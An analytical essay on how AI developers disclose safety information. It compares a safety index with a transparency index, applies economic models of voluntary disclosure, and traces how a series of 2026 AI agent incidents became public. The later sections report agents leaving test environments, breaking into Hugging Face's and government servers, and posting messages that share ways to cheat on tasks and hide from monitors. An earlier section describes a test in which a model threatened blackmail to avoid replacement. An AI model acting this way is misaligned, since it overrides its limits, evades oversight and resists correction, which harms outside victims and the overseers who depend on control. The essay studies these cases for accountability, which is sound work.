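The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. They grouped it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged each company's grades within each area and then across the six areas.

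Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Eight companies appear in both indexes.

| Company | Transparency score, 2024 | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | C | B- |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | F | D- |
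| Meta | 60 | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | D- | D |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | F | D- |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | F | D |

The two indexes agree fairly well about which companies are at the top and near the bottom. DeepSeek is the main exception, with a middling transparency score and an F for safety. It earned transparency points for disclosing a good deal about how it built its model, but it had published no safety framework for the panel to grade.

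Three leading companies got better grades for information sharing than for safety overall, but the information-sharing grade measures more than how much a company publishes. One of its ten indicators is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could therefore disclose a great deal and still lose marks for disagreeing with the statement. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

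The grades depend heavily on who sat on the panel. The institute set no fixed weights within an area, so one reviewer could base a grade mostly on outside testing and another mostly on internal tests. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or split between B and D. The panel included a founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation and prominent academics who have warned about catastrophic risk. A panel of industry engineers might well have graded differently. Outsiders can challenge the transparency index more easily, because its criteria are public and each point has a stated justification.

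The safety index adds most through its survey, which asks about matters that companies rarely publish, such as internal deployment and their financial ties to external evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, which had taken part in the previous edition. (The survey also covers whistleblowing policies.)

Another weakness of the grades is that a reader could easily take first place for risk assessment to mean that a company's tests are safe to run. The panel put OpenAI first in that area, with a C+, partly because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The institute published that grade in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI may well have deserved its place, since the area covers what a company tests for and who checks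 the results.

### Late, missing and thinner documents

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Goldman. When a card is late, people are already using the model while outsiders have no safety results to examine. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no card at all, saying it wasn't a frontier model. By that reasoning, the company can decide for each model whether it owes the public a card.

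Some companies published less than they had for earlier models. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful content it had considered, such as material on terrorism or self-harm, and unqualified medical advice. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure elsewhere. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems caught misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. Its card for o3 had little on enforcement beyond a remark that the model could refuse to call the image generator. OpenAI might have described its enforcement elsewhere, but it could have pointed to a fuller account in the report it wrote for the 2025 index.

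As of July 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had no published safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute had urged Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai's strategy for the most extreme risks was to defer to government guidance, which the panel called "complete passivity". xAI had published a framework, but the panel complained of "gaping holes" in the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. The panel also found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

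The more open companies weakened their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some made a pause conditional on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) called this a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Outsiders could notice the retreat because the companies had published their promises. A company with no framework can't be criticized for weakening one, so this kind of criticism falls hardest on the companies that publish most.

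When companies decline to answer, they usually cite trade secrets or security. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer for 27 of the 100 transparency indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Google withheld its training computation, saying exact figures could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods. Some of this caution is reasonable, but companies can also disclose new information when asked directly. Of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration, 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their models' weights, according to research cited by Wan and colleagues. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect weights, some for the first time. The eight included Anthropic and Google, although both cite security when they decline other questions.

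### Bad news that companies chose to publish

The case for self-disclosure rests on companies publishing results they could have kept quiet. Anthropic published one in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Its testers had placed the model in a fictional company and given it access to the staff's emails. The model learned from the emails that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. When the testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone, so the result, like the escape rate for Opus 5.5, doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

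Anthropic's candour brought it bad publicity. News outlets reported in headlines that the model would scheme and blackmail, and people on social media attacked the company over another test, in which the model had reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct. Goldman worried that the backlash would teach other companies to say less. Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on Anthropic's AI platform, had told her that the company wanted to push all developers to improve safely, in what it calls a "race to the top".

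Anthropic ran the blackmail test on an unreleased model, so an outsider could hardly have discovered the result alone. That makes the disclosure valuable to some degree. But Anthropic also stood to gain from it, since a company that sells itself as careful benefits from showing that it looks hard for problems. And one embarrassing result doesn't show how many others the company left unpublished.

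Goldman's fear has not come true for the two companies that publish most about risk. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had a poor refusal rate, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI also published figures on how its models handled sensitive conversations. Wan and colleagues say OpenAI disclosed much more on this subject than Anthropic did, although none of their indicators covers it.

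### Published is not the same as true

Neither index can establish that a company is telling the truth. IBM earned a point for disclosing that its Granite model cost $10 million, with $4 million spent on processing data and $2 million on each of three other stages. There is no particular reason to doubt these numbers, but the team gave the point because IBM had stated a cost, so invented figures would have earned it too. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find such a cost very hard to estimate. Similarly, a company gets credit for publishing a whistleblower policy whether or not it follows that policy.

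The safety index has the same problem, but it is less obvious because a letter grade looks like a judgement on conduct. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It calls this a significant limitation. An expert can tell that a framework is vague or that a test is badly designed, but the panel could determine whether staff followed the framework or ran the test as described only if a journalist or an insider had already made the facts public.

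Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, says that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report". A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the developer was dishonest, since small changes in how testers question a model can alter its score. An outsider needs the original test to tell whether a mismatch comes from such changes or from a false report. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation.

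## Why does competition not force companies to disclose everything?

A company whose AI models are unusually safe has an incentive to prove it, since cautious customers will pay more for them. Two economics papers from 1981 showed that this incentive can lead every company to disclose, even those with bad news, a result economists call unravelling.

In a simple example, five companies have safety scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on a scale that everyone accepts. Each company knows its own score, but customers know only the five scores and not which company has which. Customers pay in proportion to the safety they expect, so if nobody publishes, they pay every company for the average, 0.5. The company with 0.9 can earn more by publishing, so it does. The other four now average 0.4, so the company with 0.7 publishes too. The remaining three average 0.3, so the company with 0.5 publishes.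 The last two average 0.2, so the company with 0.3 publishes. Only the company with 0.1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and everyone can work out its score because the other four are known.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who can't lie about how many apples are in a box. If the seller says the box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The argument works even for a monopolist, because the buyers' suspicion forces the seller to disclose. The small number of frontier developers is therefore not in itself a reason for the argument to fail. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for anyone who supplies information to influence a decision, including a regulated firm dealing with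 its regulator.

The argument needs several things to be true:

- The company cannot lie, and outsiders can check what it publishes at no cost.
- Publishing costs the company nothing.
- Everyone knows that the company has the information.
- Readers assume the worst about anything it leaves out.
- The people who decide what to pay care about the quality in question.

AI safety only partly meets the last condition. Grossman's buyers care how many apples they get, but much of the danger from AI falls on people who are not buying anything, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Customers may pay extra for a model that won't delete their own files, but they have little reason to pay for one that is less likely to attack a stranger. Pressure to disclose dangers of that sort has to come from governments, investors or public opinion. The other conditions matter whoever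 applies the pressure.

### When publishing has a cost

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* derives the result for a general case. The result becomes very simple if safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose publishing costs a company c, measured in the same units as the scores. Let t be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Companies below t stay silent, so their scores run evenly from 0 to t and average t/2, which is what customers will pay any of them. A company with score t nets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent. Setting t − c = t/2 gives t = 2c.

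With a disclosure cost of 0.2, every company below 0.4 therefore stays silent, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, every company does. In the first case, customers are right on average, because they value the silent companies at 0.2, which is those companies' true average. But they can't tell a company at 0.39 from one at 0.01, and anyone worried about catastrophe mainly wants to find the one at 0.01.

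Companies would do better on average if none of them published. Customers pay 0.5 on average either way, but when publishing costs 0.2, 60% of companies publish, and the average loss across the industry is 0.12. Smith notes that a firm in this position would like to commit to never disclosing. He adds that this may not be best for society, since other people can benefit from what a firm reveals.

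### When a company may have nothing to report

Releasing some facts would harm a company only by lowering what people think it is worth. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even these. As Smith presents it, Dye's explanation is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

Suppose again that publishing is free and scores are spread evenly, but a company has test results only with probability p. (Smith's slides use p for the opposite, the chance of having none.) Companies with results below some threshold t keep quiet. Out of all companies, a share 1 − p are silent because they have no results, and their average score is 1/2. A further share pt are silent because they have results and don't like them, and their average is t/2. Customers can't tell these companies apart, so they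 value silence at the weighted average:

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A company exactly at the threshold gets the same from publishing as from silence, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying both sides by the bottom line gives (1 − p)t + pt² = (1 − p)/2 + pt²/2, and collecting terms gives:

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

With p = 0.5, this simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The same equation gives the other rows of the table.

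| Chance that a company has results | Score below which it hides them | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When 90% of companies have results, more than two-thirds of those that stay silent are hiding theirs. Customers know this but still value a silent company at 0.24, twice the average of the hidden results, because the rest of the silent companies are untested. A fairly small doubt about whether a company has results therefore makes it much easier for the company to hide poor ones.

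Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's where outsiders can't be sure they do. Explaining why AI companies don't disclose everything requires both. A developer surely knows roughly how much computing power it used to train a model, so if it doesn't publish the figure, the likely reason is that publishing would harm it in some way. But outsiders may not know whether the same developer has counted how often its internal models get round their monitors.

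### Choosing not to know

In Dye's model, whether a company has test results is random. Real companies choose whether to run a test, and a duty to publish the results can change that choice.

Suppose the law requires companies to publish every result they have. Customers then know that a silent company has not tested its model, so they rate it as average, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing would also give a result of 0.5 on average, so the company would spend money for no expected gain. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If half of all companies have results, customers rate a silent company at 0.41, and a company that tests gets either 0.41 or its result, whichever is higher. That averages 0.59, so the company gains about 0.17 by testing.

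Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) stated the paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a less stark result with a fuller model, in which firms face different testing costs and set their own prices. A firm that must publish its test results still gains from testing, because it can adjust its price to what it learns, but it gains less than a firm that may withhold them. The public therefore sees all the results of fewer tests under mandatory disclosure, or only the good results of more tests under voluntary disclosure, and either can be better for society.

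*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) had earlier favored mandatory disclosure by sellers. Sellers who are free to hide bad news investigate more than is socially worthwhile, and a duty to disclose corrects this. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies that conclusion. If owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome. An AI developer deciding whether to test its own model usually does know more than buyers.

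Governments can require companies to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would work if regulators knew exactly which tests to require, but regulators rarely do. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they don't require tests of how long the brake cables last. A list of required AI tests would also have gaps, and they would probably be larger because the models' abilities change so fast.

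California's SB 53 leaves companies some room to avoid learning about their risks, because a company that has assessed little of the risk from internal use has little to summarise for the state. A company that drops a test promised in its framework risks a fine, but it may be willing to take that risk. Dye (2013) models firms that have a legal duty to disclose and consider both the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected cost of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

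This problem is probably narrower for AI than the theory implies. Developers have to test what their models can do to improve and sell them, and disclosure laws are unlikely to stop that. The tests they might stop running are those used mainly to find dangers that customers haven't noticed.

### Readers who trust silence too much

All these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this assumption in a laboratory with 324 people. In each round, one player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie about it. The other player then guessed the number. The player who saw the number earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser earned more when it was accurate.

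In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it, and guessers should take silence to mean a 1. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 did reveal it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. They were right to, because the guessers guessed too high. The guessers correctly believed that hardly anyone reveals a 1, but they underestimated how often people reveal a 2 or 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or 3.

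Over 45 rounds, guessers who were not told the hidden numbers never learned to treat silence as a 1, even when people played both roles. Play eventually reached the theoretical result in sessions where the experimenters revealed the number after every round. Telling players late in a session how often people disclosed each number was not enough.

Readers of system cards get very little of this immediate feedback. If a card leaves out a bad result, they may find out a year later or never. The yearly transparency scores look more like the general statistics that did not improve the players' guesses. But the players were guessing numbers for small stakes, and professionals with money at risk may be more suspicious of silence. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which buyers bid against each other for assets of hidden quality, and the sellers did end up disclosing that quality.

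Outside the laboratory, film studios tend to keep their weaker films from critics until release, and audiences don't fully infer that these films are worse. A developer that releases a model before its system card puts customers in a similar position.

### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling works only for facts that someone can verify. In Grossman's example, a patient can check a doctor's statement of how many malpractice suits he faces, but nobody can check his claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. A bad doctor can make that claim just as easily, so patients learn nothing from whether a doctor makes it.

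A company's promises have the same weakness. No existing fact can show whether a promise to hold back a dangerous model is true or false, so companies can publish the same promise whether or not they mean it. Competition therefore can't distinguish sincere promises from insincere ones until a company has to keep one, and perhaps not even then if the company decides in private. The same goes for claims about internal conduct, unless an auditor with access can confirm them.

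Grossman did find a substitute for some claims of this kind. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the maker can offer a warranty against breakdowns. A maker who offers less than a full warranty arouses suspicion, much as silence does. An AI company could similarly accept liability for defined harms. That might work well when an agent wipes a customer's database, but a promise to pay for a catastrophe means little if the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

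### Reporting the best of ten

A company can also mislead readers with true, easily checked results by leaving out others. In his main argument, Milgrom assumes the buyer can verify that the seller has reported everything it knows. This is a much stronger assumption than assuming the buyer can verify each published number, and it rarely holds for AI companies.

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 70 on some test. Measured scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company tests one version and publishes the result, the published score will be 70 on average, but if it tests all ten and publishes only the highest score, the average will be about 73.1.

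Publishing only the best of ten results raises the expected score. If F(x) is the chance that one result falls below x, the chance that all ten do is F(x)^10. When errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.1 points if the standard deviation is 2 points. The best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so the first few extra attempts help most. A company could likewise run ten tests for dangerous behaviour and publish the lowest rate.

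In a version of this that Milgrom analysed, a salesman has N facts about a product, but the buyer can take in only k of them, so the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one he has heard. But he can reason this way only because he knows there are other facts. Someone who thinks 73.1 came from the only test, when it was the best of ten equally good versions, won't know to subtract the 3.1 points of luck.

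*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The Arena let a small group of preferred providers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries during the period the paper covers. The statistical method that turns votes into rankings assumes an unbiased sample, and selective publication breaks that assumption.

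In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score found by about 100 points. On the Arena's chess-style scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons. The researchers then submitted several private variants to the real Arena and found that a provider could gain an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

A reasonable defence of the practice is that companies try out versions of a product and release the one people like best, and if the versions really differ, the winner is better. The gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are spread, so ten very similar models would produce much less than 100 points. But the experiment with identical models shows that part of the advantage can be luck. New votes after release would gradually remove that part if the ranking counted only those votes. Publishing the number of variants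 tested would also help, because readers could then correct for luck themselves.

System cards are harder to correct because no outsider has a record of all the tests companies run internally, whereas the Arena's organisers had a record of what each company had submitted.

A company can also influence its results by choosing what counts as a pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A statement that a model falls below a danger threshold works like such a certificate, since readers don't learn how close the model came. In the paper's analysis, a planner can improve what buyers learn by raising the standard. Anthropic made the certificate easier to get when it narrowed its threshold for novel weapons.

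### Good reasons for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, and most of these act like the disclosure cost c in Verrecchia's model. The reasons differ in who bears the cost and in whether it is higher for companies with something to hide.

The need to protect trade secrets comes closest to explaining why AI companies don't disclose everything. Smith explains that a company is happy to announce an advance its rivals can't copy, because the news may discourage them, but has reason to hide information that would help them or attract new ones. This is a good argument for keeping training methods and data sources private, but a much weaker one for withholding how often a model misbehaves, because a rival could learn almost nothing from that about how to build a model.

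A company that describes exactly how it protects its model's weights helps thieves, and it tends to help them more when the protection is weaker. So the companies with the worst security may also have the strongest legitimate reason to say nothing about it, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is silent to protect the weights or to avoid criticism. Companies can often describe their security in general terms without helping an attacker, as eight of the 13 in the transparency index did.

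Misuse is different because most of the harm falls on the public. If a company published the full results of a test on biological weapons, including the answers that worked, it might suffer little of the harm that followed. A company that considered only its own interests could therefore publish too much. The sensible course is to give the details to officials who can keep them confidential and publish only the conclusion. The EU's code of practice already separates full reports from public summaries in roughly this way.

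Legal exposure most weakens the case for voluntary disclosure, because disclosing the worst news carries the greatest legal risk. Alabama, for example, drew on an OpenAI blog post to write its subpoena. A cautious lawyer might well advise other companies to publish less. But the threat of litigation can also encourage disclosure, since managers may fear being sued for not disclosing bad news in time.

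Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain. In those models, managers care only about their company's short-term price, but a manager may also want a reputation for being forthcoming. Wanting that reputation could explain why Anthropic published its blackmail test, but it gives less reason to expect a company to be candid about an incident serious enough to end in court.

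## How did the AI agent incidents of 2026 become public?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a series of 2026 incidents in which AI agents left the company's training or testing environments and reached other people's systems without permission. Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents. The companies were not always the first to disclose them, so these cases offer an unusual chance to compare what a developer knew with what it had told anyone.

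The *detection lag* is the time between an incident and the company's discovery of it. The *disclosure lag* is the time from that discovery until the company tells those affected, the authorities or the public. Many of the dates needed to calculate these lags are unknown.

| Incident | When it happened | Company found out | Company told those affected | Became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
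| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | From May | Some weeks before 4 September | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters |
| OpenAI: Wikipedia | Unknown, possibly May | Unknown | Unknown | October | Wikimedia Foundation |
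| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 23 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI: New South Wales bushfire data | June | Unknown | Unknown | October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| Meta: outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Meta |
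| OpenAI: University of New Mexico library | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 23 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: two federal agencies' websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: US Department of Education website | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September | Transluce, a research lab |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT users' images | Unknown | Unknown | Users not told individually | October | OpenAI |
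| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 12 October | Officials |
| Anthropic: Georgia vote data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 October | A press report |

### Who spoke first

The companies gave the first public account of five of these 14 incidents. Those affected, or their governments, were the first to reveal four, outside researchers two and journalists two. It isn't clear who first revealed the remaining incident, the attempt on the University of New Mexico's library.

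None of the 14 incidents was public before 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, although at least five had begun by the end of June. Every disclosure by a developer therefore came after a victim had gone public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported their own cases in the weeks after the attack. The two companies may have already known about these cases and withheld them, or the attack may have prompted them to search their records for the first time. The dates missing from the table's third column would show which explanation is correct.

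Anthropic's announcement is one of the better examples of self-disclosure. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 July the company said its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner. The roundup mentions no victim or reporter who had made the incidents public earlier. But some of them dated from April, at least three months before the announcement, and the public can't tell how much of that time the company took to detect them.

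OpenAI's disclosure about American government websites was less clearly unprompted. On 25 September the company said that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said it had found no use of SEC credentials and no access to non-public information. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce published its own investigation the same day. Transluce had found an unsuccessful attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack a Department of Education website, and had already told OpenAI about new details of its agents' activities on government sites. OpenAI may have been about to publish anyway, but by then it knew that outsiders had some of the details.

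OpenAI's stronger cases of self-disclosure came in October. According to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, the company revealed that agents in its research environment had put 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites. The sites did not list the images publicly, but anyone with a direct link could open them. An outsider who found one would have had trouble tracing it to OpenAI. The company had removed identifying details before using the images for training, so it could not trace their owners to warn them individually. It did not say when the agents had posted the images.

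Organisations outside the companies discovered other cases from that month. While checking its own systems, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits and had tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool (Infostart, *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba*, 2026). The edits were tests that readers never saw, but the agents had also sent millions of automated queries, which may have contributed to an outage in May.

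Two of Anthropic's cases appear in a November lawsuit against five AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges, citing press reports, that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report and that one bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The complaint gives no date for either event. The plaintiffs are campaigning organisations that want a court to restrain the companies.

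### What OpenAI had not noticed

OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents about nine days after it began. The attack started on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was also affected, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked some of its own systems. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same event.

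OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and disclosed the incident publicly a day later. Nearly all of the delay described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* passed before OpenAI knew, although the title suggests that the company was holding back.

The Record pointed out that OpenAI's first statement did not say what data its agents had reached or how long they had had access. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI (2026) added a short list of points to its statement two days later. Forlini (2026) headlined the contrast as *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The full technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, a delay of the kind that a single date for when an incident "became public" leaves out. According to the report, the agents had run their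 own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and read 956 secrets, such as credentials, stored on OpenAI's own systems.

The figure of nine days also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI says that in late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent posting messages for other agents and getting internet access it was not allowed to have. The company says the significance of this was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to an incident on 5 July. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The two accounts differ mainly over blame. In both, someone at OpenAI had seen part of the problem well before the people who could have stopped it understood it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging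 Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked the outside firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the warnings in May.

### What OpenAI had noticed

The Medicare case is the only one in the table with enough dates to measure each lag separately and show that both were long. The dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out these messages day by day.

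Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent doing an ordinary research task on medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, so the detection lag was at most 54 days. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, which makes the disclosure lag at least 29 days.

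OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew the government server was vulnerable and had not told the government. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same vulnerability, which is the most concrete risk from delayed disclosure in any of these cases.

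Australia was partly responsible for the further delay before the public found out. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". An agency has a good reason to keep a security flaw secret while fixing it, but that reason was weaker once the portal was offline, about a week before the news came out.

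OpenAI told the public nothing about its agents' activity on the German-language wiki until others had revealed it. The site, for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From May, OpenAI's agents posted many thousands of messages there, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June. In late August, a group of researchers looking for traces of AI agents online found the messages, many signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher". The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

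Reuters published the findings on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said that the wiki activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face attack because the two were unrelated. That is reasonable, but OpenAI could have published a separate report.

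The next day OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and said that its disclosure practices "need to expand". Reuters asked why the company had waited for the news story, but it did not immediately answer (*OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026).

### Why the two lags need different remedies

Reporting deadlines, such as California's 15 days, do little about an incident until someone at the company discovers it, so even a very strict deadline would not have made OpenAI tell Hugging Face anything on 12 July. Monitoring might have led OpenAI to do so, but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

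Searching old records is slower and more expensive than monitoring agents while they run. OpenAI is using AI systems to read about 50 petabytes of data, month by month, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to newmoney's *AI agents*. The company attributes its delay in reporting the New South Wales case to this volume. In that case, agents got into a state government website in June and reached bushfire records that were not public. The volume could plausibly explain slow detection, which supports the case for monitoring.

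A deadline could have helped in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to give notice within 15 days of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks before it did. A named contact in each government would have saved another day or more by getting the notice to the right people.

OpenAI has since set its own targets for disclosing incidents. An Australian ministerial aide, summarising news coverage in an email of 18 September, wrote that the company would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The disclosure of the Medicare incident would have missed both targets, as 30 business days passed between OpenAI's internal record and the public news. But by the aide's description, the company decides when an incident is ready, so it could meet the six-day target and still be slow to disclose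 incidents.

Deadlines can also lengthen the detection lag. A company that must report every incident it finds, and may face a lawsuit afterwards, has a reason to search less, just as a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. And if the deadline runs only from the day senior staff learn of an incident, the company gains time when warnings reach them slowly. To cover both lags, a law would need to require monitoring as well as reporting, and to count the deadline from when any responsible employee recognised the problem.

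### What OpenAI told legislators and governments

Legislators learned less from OpenAI than the organisations it had notified did. Koch and his co-authors say OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents, based on a post by Pat Ryan, a New York congressman, that gives only one side of the exchange. In Australia, the documents on Medicare became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked the government for them. They show that OpenAI gave the agency a short technical notice and offered to explain more, and that officials worried the company might go public before the government was ready.

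Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in September that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). The article also reports that the incidents on government sites took place without the company's knowledge. Altman's admission of slowness fits the Medicare incident better than the wiki incident, which OpenAI had not disclosed by the time the researchers did.

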